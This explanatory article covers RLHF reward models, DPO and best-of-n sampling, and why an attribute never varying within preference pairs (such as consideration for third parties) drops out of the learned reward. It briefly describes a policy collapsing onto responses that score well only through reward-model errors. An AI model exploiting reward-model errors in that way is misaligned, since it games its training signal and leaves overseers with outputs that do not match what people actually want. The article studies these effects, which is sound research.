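# Attributes that never vary in preference data, and what reward models and optimisation do with them

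## How does a reward model learn from compared responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a set of methods for training language models on human choices. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each response a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used it for their own models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

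Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. One response may be longer or more accurate than the other, while both are polite and both leave out the people the advice affects. An attribute is any property of a response, or of its consequences, that someone might care about. An attribute is held constant if it has the same value in both responses of every pair in a dataset, even if that value changes from one prompt to the next. It is not obvious what human choices can teach a reward model about such attributes, or what happens to them when a developer trains a language model hard on the reward model's scores.

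### Why train on choices at all

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. A designer usually writes the reward as a formula. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. That formula has no term for the electricity bill, so saving electricity doesn't increase the reward. Hand-written objectives tend to have such gaps, and optimising an incomplete objective provably does harm under some conditions.

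A thermostat's designer can notice the energy bill and add a term for it to the reward function, but nobody knows how to write the full list of terms for a chat assistant. For example, Lambert asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both. Most readers will like one better, but no one has a formula that explains why.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues replaced the formula with a person's judgement. The person compared short stretches of a program's behaviour, in Atari games and other tasks, and the system fitted a reward function to those comparisons. The approach was meant for tasks that had no reward function. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. Its three-step recipe became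 standard.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also lists demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques and free-text comments as forms of human feedback, but most of the methods it covers take only pairwise choices as input. Pairwise choices are appealing partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

### One prompt through the pipeline

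Suppose a user writes that the neighbour practises the drums every evening, and asks what to do about it.

Before preference training, the model has already learned to answer questions. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and a language model viewed this way is called a policy. The policy before preference training is called the reference model.

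The developer samples two responses from the language model. Response A advises the user to keep a log of dates and times, explains which office handles noise complaints, and includes a draft letter. Response B only suggests complaining to the council. Both are somewhat helpful, but A is clearly more so. Neither discusses the neighbour, including why the practice happens in the evening, whether a conversation might settle things, or how a formal complaint would affect them.

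A rater reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Some rating screens also ask how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. A "chosen" response is better than the alternative shown, but it isn't necessarily good. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses and the label, but not the rater's reasons.

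InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The raters came from a team of 40 contractors. In most popular open datasets today, a language model replaces the human raters, but the data format is the same.

### Fitting the reward model

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes the fine-tuned language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt x and response y into one number, the score r(x, y). The scores have to explain the raters' choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model:

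P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater chooses y₁ over y₂. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap between the scores gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

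L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Say the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 18% and the loss 1.70. In both cases a training step pushes A's score up and B's down, but the push is about four and a half times as strong in the second case, where the prediction was wrong. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to give higher scores to responses with the features that tend to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. In this pair, those would be the log, the letter and the general level of detail.

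The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the predicted choice. More generally, Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice the same. An attribute that both responses share cancels in a similar way, given an assumption about how attributes add up to a score.

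A single choice also does not show how much each difference between the responses mattered to the rater. In Zhao's example, the chosen answer to a medical question is cautious about uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter but omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, so the reward model has to infer this from many other pairs and extrapolate where it has none. This is one reason Zhao treats the Bradley-Terry model as a convenient approximation. Another is that real labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions and disagreement between raters.

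### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the raters can go home. The developer takes a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), lets the policy write responses, scores them, and uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

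The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and is fairly reliable only for responses similar to those raters saw. Zhao warns that without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well because of errors in the reward model.

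This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Nobody computes it in practice, because that would require going through every possible response, but the formula still shows the effect of β. If the reference model was equally likely to write A and B, and A scores 1.5 higher, then with β = 1 the trained policy is about 4.5 times as likely to write A as B. With β = 0.5 it is about 20 times as likely, and with β = 5 only about 1.35 times. Under this ideal solution, how common a response becomes depends only on its probability under the reference model and its score.

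The method was very good at producing answers that people like. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, though both models had 175 billion parameters. Raters even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3.

Recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used roughly a million preference pairs, then applied reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check. Training on checkable tasks has since taken up a growing share of the computing budget. Preference training remains one of several stages and covers qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and, presumably, consideration for a neighbour.

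### Two shortcuts: DPO and best-of-n sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It runs the exact solution above in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and for two responses to the same prompt that extra term cancels. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

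L_DPO = −log σ(β · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

The DPO loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. DPO uses the same pairs as the longer pipeline and makes the same assumption about how raters choose. Lambert reports that training often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more. Total probability is fixed, so other responses must become more likely, and some researchers suspect that the probability shifts to behaviours that appear in neither response.

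Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Researchers often use it as a baseline for other methods, and Lambert writes that the expensive tiers of some chat products rely on related techniques. It is also the simplest setting for understanding what a reward model does. If the system draws sixteen responses to the question about the drums and three of them suggest talking to the neighbour first, the scores alone decide whether one of those three reaches the user. If none of the sixteen suggests it, the user won't get that suggestion, however the responses are scored.

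### What the text shows and what happens afterwards

Whether a response includes anything about the neighbour's side is easy to confuse with what happens to the neighbour after the user acts on the advice. The first is a fact about the text that anyone can check by reading, and it is the same for A and B. The second is a consequence, which might be a fine, a feud, a friendly agreement about hours, or nothing if the user loses interest. The rater never learns the outcome, which comes weeks later.

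A and B may well have different consequences even though the visible trait is the same in both. Response A includes a finished letter, and people are more likely to send a letter that is already written. The more helpful response could therefore be worse for the neighbour, and nothing on the rater's screen would show it. The text can also differ without changing the consequence. If A opened with a kind sentence about the neighbour but kept the same log and letter, it might lead to exactly the same complaint.

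### The hope and the doubt

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to follow implicit intentions as well as explicit instructions, and they counted avoiding "physical, psychological, or social harm to people or the environment" among the implicit ones. Human choices looked like a promising way to teach this because raters can judge responses by whatever they care about, including things no designer would have thought to write down. A rater who cares about neighbours can pick the more considerate response when there is one. There was also some evidence that models generalise beyond their training data. InstructGPT could summarise code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such tasks were very rare in the fine-tuning set. Regard for other people might generalise in a similar way. Ouyang and colleagues noted, however, that the procedure aligns a model with the preferences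 of a particular group, mostly the contractors and researchers involved, and not with human values at large.

Choosing between A and B gives a rater no way to express a view about the neighbour, even a strong one. Zhao makes the same point about truthfulness: if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn from the data when to refuse and how to format an answer, but not the finer distinctions. The way developers build the pairs therefore limits what a reward model can learn.

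Even a real difference between two responses may not show up in the votes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models raters with limited attention and shows that comparisons alone cannot, in general, separate what raters value from what they notice and what they pick by default. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this. Suppose one of the two responses did include a sentence about the neighbour, halfway down, and the votes still split evenly. The vote count would be the same whether the raters read the sentence and didn't care or skimmed past it.

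## Why does an attribute that never varies drop out of the learned reward?

Both answers to the drumming question left out the neighbour, so the rater's choice couldn't depend on that omission. If an attribute has the same value in both responses of every pair, the weight a reward model gives it has no effect on how well the model fits the data. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help determine that weight.

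### The cancellation

Assume that the score is a weighted sum of attributes:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing response y to prompt x, and w holds the weight of each attribute. As before, only the difference between two scores matters:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = w · Δφ, where Δφ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)

When both responses have the same value of attribute k, the k-th entry of Δφ is zero, so w_k drops out of the difference. If this happens in every pair, w_k does not appear in the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to all the raters' choices together.

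Suppose the log in response A is worth 0.6 and the draft letter 0.9, so that A is again 1.5 ahead of B, which has neither. Now add a third attribute, consideration for the neighbour, which has the value 0 in both responses. The gap stays at 1.5 whether the new attribute's weight is 5 or −5. It would also stay at 1.5 if both responses had considered the neighbour, since both scores would shift by the same amount. The weight affects the comparison only when a response differs from those in the data on this attribute. A reply that suggests a friendly chat with the drummer, with no log and no letter, scores 5 with the first weight and −5 with the second, against 1.5 for A.

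Statisticians call a weight identified if enough data of the given kind would pin it down. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model with a linear score is a logistic regression on the differences Δφ. The standard formula for the information that a dataset holds about the weights, the Fisher information matrix, then becomes

I(w) = Σᵢ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) Δφᵢ Δφᵢᵀ

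The sum runs over the pairs, and σᵢ is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first response of pair i. The inverse of this matrix gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights. An attribute k with Δφ = 0 in every pair gives the matrix a row and a column of zeros, so the matrix has no inverse, and the pairs place no limit on the uncertainty about the weight w_k. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_k is also zero, so in this linear model, training on the pairs leaves w_k at its initial value.

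Shen and colleagues leave the constant bias term out of the last layer of their reward models for the same reason. The term amounts to an attribute with the value 1 in every response.

If an attribute is constant across the whole dataset, the argument also applies to neural networks, even though they don't compute a weighted sum of named attributes. Suppose no training response considers the neighbour. The preference pairs then constrain the network's scores only for responses that don't consider the neighbour. Two networks that give those responses the same scores have the same loss, even if they score responses that do consider the neighbour very differently. How a trained network scores responses that consider the neighbour depends on other things, such as what it learned before it saw any preferences.

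### The same rule in economics

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces DPO back to Daniel McFadden's 1974 logit model of choice. Economists use such models to predict choices such as how people travel to work. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a SAS statistical program, cites Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice for the rule that only differences in utility matter. Its example is a commuter who can take a car or a bus. The commuter's age is the same either way, so it can't have an effect of its own on the choice. The model can estimate only how much more (or less) age favours the bus than the car. The program issues a warning if a user enters a variable that is the same for every alternative. A similar warning would be harder to build for chat data, because nobody has a complete list of the variables.

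An unidentified weight has already caused trouble in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines a common set-up in which people compare two equally long stretches of a program's behaviour, and the model explains their choice by the total reward in each. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same total to both stretches, so it cancels. But the constant can change which policy is best when a program can end its task early, because the program then controls how many steps it takes. In one of the paper's examples, a grid world where every step loses one point, the best policy heads straight for the goal. If every step earned one point instead, the best policy would avoid the goal for ever, yet the comparisons would look the same. Knox and colleagues found that the standard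 model performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind without a workaround.

The number of steps was constant in every comparison, but the trained program could vary it. A chat model can likewise vary attributes that were constant in its preference data. Adding a constant to the scores of all possible responses to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But an attribute held constant in the data adds the same amount only to the responses that raters compared, and the policy can write responses in which the attribute differs.

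### Four ways to lose the signal

An attribute's weight can be missing from the learned reward for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. For example, if no response in the dataset considers a third party, no analysis of that dataset can recover the weight on doing so, and someone has to write a response that does.

An attribute can vary widely across a dataset without varying within any pair of responses that raters compare. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, give the example of secular and traditional values. If the two responses to each prompt are either both secular or both traditional, the dataset can't measure a preference between the two kinds of values, however many responses of each kind it contains. They call a preference measurable if the attribute differs within pairs, and expressed if it also predicts which response raters choose.

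An attribute that changes only between prompts can still affect the value of something else. Let m be 1 if both responses consider the neighbour and 0 if neither does, and let b be 1 for a response with a draft letter. Suppose the score is

r = w_m·m + w_b·b + w_mb·m·b

If only the first response has a letter, the difference in scores is w_b + w_mb·m. The main effect w_m cancels, but the interaction w_mb remains. Pairs with m = 0 identify w_b, and pairs with m = 1 then identify w_mb. So the data might show that raters value a letter less when the response also considers the neighbour, but not whether they value considering the neighbour. Age likewise affects the commuter's choice through its interaction with the type of transport.

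The data can't determine the main effect, which is easier to see in a graph with a dot for every response and a line between any two that a rater compared. As *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes in a proof, two sets of scores with the same differences along every line can still differ by a constant on each connected cluster of dots. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, no cluster extends beyond one prompt, so the data don't fix the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's. A neural network shares parameters between prompts and will produce some relative level anyway. *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

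Attributes can also vary only together. Suppose that whenever one response in a pair considers the neighbour and the other doesn't, the considerate one is also longer, and that length never differs otherwise. If both attributes are coded as yes or no, their differences are always equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If that sum is 1.2, the data fit equally well with 1.2 for length and 0 for consideration, with the reverse, or with 3 for length and −1.8 for consideration. Neither attribute has a row of zeros in the information matrix, so checking them one at a time would miss the problem. Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, but a correlation of 0.95 between the two differences still makes the standard error of each weight roughly three times as large as it would be without any correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about seven times as large.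 Movva and colleagues control for length when they estimate what raters prefer. They caution that their features predict choices but may not cause them, though a reward model can learn a predictive feature in either case.

Finally, an attribute may differ between two responses without the raters noticing. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one response over the other are

ℓ = η + β·Δ*

where Δ* is the difference in value that the rater would find after careful thought, β is the attention the rater pays to it, and η covers defaults such as a habit of picking the tidier answer. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" if Δ* is small and "hard because hidden" if β is. When attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels.

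For the reward model, an attribute that varies without raters noticing is in one respect worse than one that never varies. The data leave a constant attribute's weight undetermined, but they can give a precise estimate close to zero for an unnoticed one, because its variation can make its entry in the information matrix large. That estimate describes how raters voted, but not what they would value on reflection.

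Uneven attention can also distort the ranking of responses. Xing constructs an example with three responses worth 2, 1 and 0. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but raters see the gap between the second and third far more clearly than the other gaps. The fitted Bradley-Terry model then ranks the second response above the first. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, contain cycles that no single score can represent. Uneven attention would produce cycles of this kind, but there are other possible explanations, such as tastes that don't form a consistent ranking.

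### How rare is too rare?

In a large dataset, almost any attribute will usually differ within a few pairs, so perfect constancy is an extreme case. But the information matrix shows that a few pairs provide little information about the attribute's weight in the learned reward.

Suppose a yes-or-no attribute differs in a share p of n pairs. Each of those np pairs adds σ(1 − σ) to the attribute's entry in the matrix, and this is never more than 1/4. The entry is therefore at most np/4, and the standard error of the weight is at least about

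1 / √(np/4) = 2 / √(np)

The unit is the logit, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures score differences.

| Pairs in the dataset | Attribute differs in 0.1% | in 1% | in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

A weight of 0.5 turns an even choice into one of about 62 to 38, which is a fairly strong preference. With 10,000 pairs and p = 0.1%, only ten pairs differ in the attribute and so help estimate its weight. The standard error is then 0.63, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about one time in five. With p = 10%, the standard error falls to 0.063, and the same preference would be easy to detect.

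These are best cases. A pair is most informative when the choice is otherwise close. If other differences between the responses make the choice 95-to-5, σ(1 − σ) falls to less than a fifth of its maximum, and the standard error more than doubles. Shen and colleagues compare such pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result shows little about either player. The error rises further if the attribute is correlated with others.

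For comparison, Movva and colleagues list some features that often differ between the two responses in a pair. Markdown formatting differs in 45% of the Chatbot Arena data, and refusal in 16%. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, one response gives more substantive information about abortion than the other in 4% of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the effect of a feature that differs in 4% of them could still be estimated with a standard error of about 0.1. But the method describes each dataset with only 32 features, which favours common differences, so an attribute that differs in one pair per thousand probably wouldn't make the list.

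Choosing which pairs to label can help. Shen and colleagues select pairs that make the determinant of the information matrix as large as possible, which favours pairs with varied differences. They tested this with simulated raters, picking between 125 and 1,000 pairs per round from 20,000 candidates. Their method learned more from the same number of labels than the other methods they tried. If an attribute differed in 0.1% of such a pool, about 20 pairs would be useful, and a random selection of 1,000 would include about one of them. If the attribute differed in none, the determinant would be zero whichever pairs they picked.

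### When the network sees two responses as nearly the same

Even a pair that differs in the right attribute may barely train the model. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analysed how far a single pair pushes a reward model's parameters. Write h_c and h_r for the network's final internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, the lists of numbers from which its last layer computes the scores, and d for the difference between those scores. Then

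size of gradient ≤ (1 − σ(d)) · K · ‖h_c − h_r‖

The first factor is the prediction error, the last is the distance between the two representations, and K depends on the network. For the last layer alone, the relation is an equality with K = 1. For the rest of the network, it is an upper bound that requires a smoothness assumption. If the two representations are identical, the pair has no effect on the last layer. This is the same cancellation as before, applied to features the network has learned rather than attributes a person might list.

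To separate the two factors, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that the gradient still grew strongly with distance. They then looked at RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. Its Reasoning pairs, where a correct solution may differ from a faulty one by a single mistake, were the closest together and produced the weakest gradients. Its Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request, were much further apart.

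Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the average distance to that pair's own distance. They trained two small models, of roughly 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Compared with the ordinary loss, NormBT raised accuracy on Reasoning by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations of model and dataset, and raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1 to 2. Some other scores fell, including accuracy on the Chat category, which dropped from 86.0% to 83.8% in one combination. On RewardBench-2, a harder successor, one of the models improved from 30.1% to 34.2%.

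Xie and colleagues treat the effect of distance as a bias, whereas in the analysis by Shen and colleagues a large difference is desirable because it makes a pair more informative. Both can be right, since a large difference is informative if the features are the ones that matter, but in a trained network much of the distance may come from topic and wording. Two answers that differ only in one sentence about the neighbour would probably lie close together, so a model trained with the ordinary loss would learn slowly from the pair that isolates the attribute. NormBT should help with such pairs, but it can't help with an attribute held constant, because it multiplies the whole vector of differences by one number, which leaves a difference of zero unchanged.

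### Do absolute ratings and anchors help?

Comparisons discard the level of a score, so it seems natural to ask raters for the level directly. Suppose raters give each response a number instead of choosing between two, and the average rating is

s(x, y) = w·a(x) + v·b(x, y) + c(x)

Here a(x) is an attribute that changes only between prompts, b(x, y) is one that differs between responses, and c(x) is everything else about the prompt that affects ratings, such as how hard the question is or how strict people are about that topic. Both w·a(x) and c(x) cancel in a comparison. A rating includes both, but only as a sum, so w can't be identified if c(x) can take any value for each prompt. Ratings identify w only if raters' standards don't shift with the attribute, as when raters use the same scale for every prompt. Even then, the weight of an attribute with a single value in the whole dataset can't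 be identified, because its contribution can't be separated from the average rating.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds a simpler anchor to ordinary comparisons, an option to reject all the responses. The score of "reject all" is fixed at zero, so a positive score means that a response is acceptable. In an experiment on film reviews, best-of-n sampling selected more than twice as many unacceptable responses at n = 32 as at n = 1. Using the anchored model as a filter cut these failures by 70%. The option would also let a rater who minds that both answers ignore the neighbour reject both, which an ordinary comparison doesn't allow.

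But Rho and Lee assume that the threshold for rejection depends on the prompt, because people tolerate more errors in a creative task than in a factual one. The model learns only the difference between each response's value and that threshold. If raters get used to inconsiderate answers about neighbours and lower their standard for such prompts, the lower threshold offsets the answers' lower value, and the attribute still drops out of the learned reward. A similar signal already exists in HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset whose raters could mark that neither response was valid, but its developers used the label only to remove those examples.

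Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, make the stronger assumption of thresholds that are the same for all prompts. Their model gives each response an average value r and a spread s, which represents disagreement among raters. Comparisons alone can't determine the level of r or the common scale of r and s. They therefore add two labels per response, showing whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, converted to standard normal scores, then

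s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

These two equations determine both unknowns, including the level of r from one prompt to the next. The proof covers only the kinds of prompts and responses that occur in the data, so it does not cover a response with a new value of the attribute. Existing datasets also rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues derived them from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. If a reward model learned from same-prompt pairs, its level across prompts is not identified, so the labels derived from it cannot supply that level.

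Comparing responses to different prompts is another way to connect the clusters. If one response answers the question about drums and the other a question about tax forms, an attribute that is constant for each prompt can differ between the two, and its weight no longer cancels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. In its experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons selected better responses than those trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, where models often learned almost nothing useful from same-prompt pairs. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps about as small as those in that setting.

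These experiments used an existing reward model in place of human raters, and a reward model scores every response on a single scale. A person would have to decide whether a decent answer about drums is better than one about tax forms, and might well choose based on which problem seems more important.

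## Is the reward model indifferent to such an attribute, or does it inherit a leaning?

A trained reward model scores every response, even though preference pairs can leave the weight on an attribute undetermined. It will score a reply that suggests a friendly chat with the drummer even if no response in its training data considered a neighbour. The model may be indifferent, so that adding the attribute to a response leaves the score unchanged. It may have an inherited leaning for or against the attribute from the language model it started as. Or it may have a carried-over leaning, because the attribute resembles something that did vary in the pairs and affected the raters' choices.

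### Where a zero weight stays zero

In a linear model, training never changes the weight of a constant attribute, so a model that starts with a weight of zero stays indifferent. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) proves the equivalent for linear regression. Gradient descent from zero stays within the span of the training data and converges to the solution with the smallest norm. A needless weight on a constant attribute would increase the norm, so this solution has none. The zero is only a default and doesn't estimate what raters want. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) also cautions that a small norm does not predict how well a model generalises.

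The same default has a different effect on attributes that always vary together. If the weights of consideration and length must add up to 1.2, training from zero gives each a weight of 0.6. The model then rewards consideration even if the raters cared only about length.

### Why a neural network is different

A reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation. Those numbers come from the language model and are not named attributes. The directions that stand for different attributes in this representation can overlap.

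Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what one training step on a pair does to the score of some other response, assuming that only the last layer changes:

change in score = η · (1 − σ(d)) · ⟨h_new, h_c − h_r⟩

As before, h is a response's internal representation and d is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The step size is η, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The score of a response that no rater has seen therefore rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's.

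Suppose the training pairs differ only in their level of detail, which the network represents as the direction (1, 0). Training moves the last layer's weights from zero to (1.5, 0). Adding a considerate sentence shifts the representation by (0.3, 0.95) in one base model and by (−0.2, 0.98) in another. The reward model built on the first therefore raises the reply's score by 0.45, and the one built on the second lowers it by 0.30, although both fit the training pairs equally well. The sentence would leave the score unchanged only if its shift were at right angles to the direction for detail.

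The leaning in this example depends on both the base model, which sets the angle, and the raters, who rewarded detail. An experiment can separate the two influences. Any difference in leaning between base models trained on the same pairs is inherited, while any difference between copies of one base model trained on different sets of pairs is carried over.

Developers usually train the whole network, and this doesn't restore indifference. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a two-layer linear network. Training changed its features only in directions that the training data covered. But the last layer's weights changed for all features, so the output could change even for an input whose features stayed the same. In their experiments with image classifiers, training the whole network gave higher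 accuracy than training only the last layer on familiar kinds of images (85% against 83%), but lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds (59% against 66%).

DPO has no separate scoring layer, and its carried-over effect depends more on the exact wording. Razin and colleagues trained models to rank four ways of agreeing with a statement above four ways of disagreeing. Ordinary reward models also ranked every paraphrase correctly, but the scores implied by DPO were right only about 2% of the time. That set-up was artificial, but DPO scores were also less accurate than ordinary reward models on paraphrases and translations when the training data came from real chats. On mathematics and code, they were as accurate or more so. A leaning that DPO carries over to considerate replies could therefore reverse when the same thought is worded differently.

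### Love and freedom

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 of them, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have 256,000. One developer had trained reward models from both Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

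Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a general pattern. They put 54 versions of the question to ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The answers included 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency, or concern with individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, or concern with relationships ("love", "friends").

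For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were not just giving some words higher scores whatever the question. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect. The Llama models leaned towards agency only relative to the Gemma models, since the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Llama models still included on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models.

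The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have less to do with values than with how the models score particular words.

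Christian and colleagues found the same agency–communion split in the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words relatively higher probabilities and Gemma 2 2B did so for communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. The team also compared the two families through the identity behind DPO, by which the log-ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. Very unlikely tokens can have huge log-ratios, so the team weighted each one by its average probability:

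score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The score used Gemma's probability as p and Llama's as q. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data removes the leaning?

Ready-made reward models often differ in their training data as well as their base model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the styles of Llama, Qwen and Gemma because popular preference datasets contain many responses from those families. To rule out such explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and preference pairs. They used either 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

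In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma model's scores had risen for words such as "choice" and fallen for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model's scores had risen for "families" and "compromises".

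The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. With about 100,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models mostly disappeared. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its leaning did not shrink during Skywork training and may have grown, and the gap between Qwen and Llama persisted even with 106,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also examined Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and these still differed strikingly. But that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

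Christian and colleagues did not measure whether agency and communion were constant within the training pairs, and these attributes probably varied. In a large chat dataset, one response will sometimes mention family or freedom more than the other. The Llama and Gemma models also moved towards each other, which suggests that the pairs contained some relevant information. The experiment shows that an inherited leaning can survive training on a lot of preference data, but it doesn't isolate the case where the data contain no information about the attribute. If an attribute were constant, the pairs would not directly correct the leaning, so it should be at least as hard to remove, unless a carried-over effect happens to cancel it.

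### Politics and dialect

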